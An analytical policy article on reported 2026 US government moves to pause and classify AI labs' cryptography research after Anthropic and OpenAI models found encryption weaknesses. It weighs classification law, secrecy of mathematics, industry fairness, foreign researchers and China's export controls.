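Much of the encryption that protects messages and payments relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. Both companies confirmed this on December 5. Most of what the public knows about the preceding months comes from anonymous sources.

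*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article that names no source for its main claims, reports that private talks between AI labs and the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, which some intelligence officials feared China could steal.

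VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). They said Google had practically stopped its cryptography research in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA also wanted to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

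On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies publicly warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA seemed to contradict this in its own notice the same day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Neither the government nor the labs identified the affected algorithms. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

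In their joint statement three days later, published by Anthropic (2026), the two labs said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings did not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, because the standards rely on different mathematics. Both labs plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

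The companies had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when." They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outside cryptographers could not check the claims. They did not mention a pause.

The NSA may want longer-lasting controls. Reuters' two sources said the agency had sent AI companies proposed rules that would:

- require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry;
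- give the NSA a first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking discovery;
- limit how far commercial customers can use AI models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not determine whether the agency meant these as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

VandeHei also claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He calls the arrangement something like "a secret regulatory regime." Anthropic's two models are the only ones the government is publicly known to have forced off the market. If there were others, officials have been secretly running something close to the licensing system that the June order said it did not authorize.

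### Which steps count as classification

The classified tests are the only part of this that clearly works like ordinary classification.

| | Classified tests | June 12 letter | GPT-5.6 request | August framework | Cryptography pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Yes | Yes, a license requirement | None stated | Executive order, but taking part is voluntary | None stated |
| Classification marking | Yes | None known | None known | Government now claims at least part is classified | None known on the labs' own findings |
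| Clearance | Required | No; nationality decided access | No; the government knew who the partners were | Required for any classified part | Reportedly proposed |
| Criminal penalty | For disclosing the tests | Up to 20 years for willfully breaking export controls | None known | For disclosing any classified part, but not for staying out | None known |
| Appeal | Declassification review or a lawsuit | To the Commerce Department; limited review in court | None known | Lawsuit over access to the text | None known |
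| End date | Required | Department withdrew it after 18 days | "Short-term," according to OpenAI | Required for any classified part | None announced |

The government would have trouble classifying the labs' cryptography findings under the current executive order, because it would not own a mathematical result just because a company reported it. The NSA can classify its own analysis of the result. But to keep the result itself secret, it cannot rely on the born secret doctrine, or on secrecy orders like those of 1978 if the labs seek no patents.

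A government contract would solve this problem for the NSA. If a small team at each lab did the research for the agency, officials could classify the team's work, and prosecutors could charge a cleared researcher who revealed it. The proposal for clearances would fit this arrangement.

The reported pause is stricter than classification in one respect. The NSA asked labs to stop looking, whereas even the "born secret" doctrine does not forbid private individuals from making a discovery. As far as anyone outside knows, a lab can legally ignore the request. But because there is no formal order, a lab has nothing to appeal and no date when the pause must end.

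The government would probably need a new statute to make such restrictions compulsory across the industry, and a ban on publication would face a First Amendment challenge. A similar question arose in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules in 2000, so the question never reached the Supreme Court.

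### The case for locking down AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, made the best-known case for treating AI research as a state secret. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he argued that training methods and model weights would soon be among the most important US defense secrets, and that labs protected them about as well as an ordinary startup would. He warned that if China stole them, the United States would lose the lead that might let it slow down for safety at a dangerous moment. He thought private companies could not keep out a determined intelligence service on their own, so he wanted isolated data centers, secure rooms for research, strict vetting and security clearances. He expected the government to be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028.

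The cryptography findings support part of his argument, because private labs found something of obvious military value before the public knew it was possible. His argument is stronger for model weights than for methods, because a competitor can discover a method independently but cannot work out another lab's weights by reasoning alone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a narrower role for the government. He said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that encryption was a "special case" because of the government's strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when." He was talking about code-breaking, not endorsing the classification of AI research in general. OpenAI also has relatively little to lose from this position, since it sells AI models rather than code-breaking methods. VandeHei, too, called the government's handling of the episode "smart,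 proactive thinking."

### Whether mathematics can stay secret

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The labs made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

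The labs' experience supports Soghoian, since two of them found weaknesses separately within months. In older cases, the length of a monopoly varied widely. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, secretly devised what was essentially the RSA method, and the MIT researchers invented it independently four years later. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful code-breaking technique now called differential cryptanalysis. The company kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and academics did not publish it until about 1990.

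IBM's secret lasted partly because few people outside government studied codes in the 1970s. AI models now let many more people search for weaknesses in encryption, so a similar secret would probably last months or a few years rather than 16. Even a short period of secrecy could be useful if organizations replace the vulnerable encryption in the meantime. Secrecy would do less to protect messages already sent, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it after finding the weakness.

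Hiding a known weakness is easier to justify than stopping the search for others. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could let a Chinese lab find the next weakness before American defenders know they need to fix it.

### Companies outside the room

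Undisclosed rules can favor the companies that helped write them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework for the administration, while companies not invited to the August meeting had to rely on press reports. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that these companies might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

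*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs and developers of open models also fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved." But the framework reportedly asks nothing of open models, and many companies with less advanced systems are likely to fall outside it, which could help them catch up. These developers therefore have a stronger complaint about uncertainty than about the framework's burden, since a small company about to build a much better model cannot find out from any public document what the government will ask of it.

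Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI, objected to leaving oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus." A civilian agency could still keep tests of a model's hacking ability secret, but it would have less reason to hide who reviews the model or how a developer can challenge the result.

### Foreign staff

The June 12 letter and the NSA's proposals could both shut out the many foreign researchers at AI labs. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the letter could cover a foreign Anthropic engineer in San Francisco. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a license to use Mythos 5. The requirement for Fable 5 lasted a few days longer.

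A clearance requirement could shut non-citizens out for much longer, because the limited access the government sometimes grants them excludes Top Secret information. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. Their employers would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the research for Americans.

Foreign researchers keep what they know when they are excluded. British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Some of those scientists then helped Britain build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. If an American lab shut out a cryptographer, they could likewise continue the work in another country, though any NDA with the lab would still apply.

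### China's export controls

China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In August 2020 the government added speech recognition, personalized recommendation methods and other AI techniques to its public catalogue of controlled technologies. A company needs a license to transfer a restricted technology abroad. The change came while the first Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and it gave Beijing a say over whether a buyer could get the app's recommendation algorithm.

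The rules cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing model weights. Open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep coming close to the American frontier, as Nolan reported.

These are export controls rather than classification, because a Chinese company can still share a listed technology with people inside China. They could still make Chinese AI less open if officials added the strongest new models to the catalogue and refused to license their export. The catalogue is public, so a Chinese company can see which technologies the government controls, while an American developer cannot look up the threshold for a covered frontier model.
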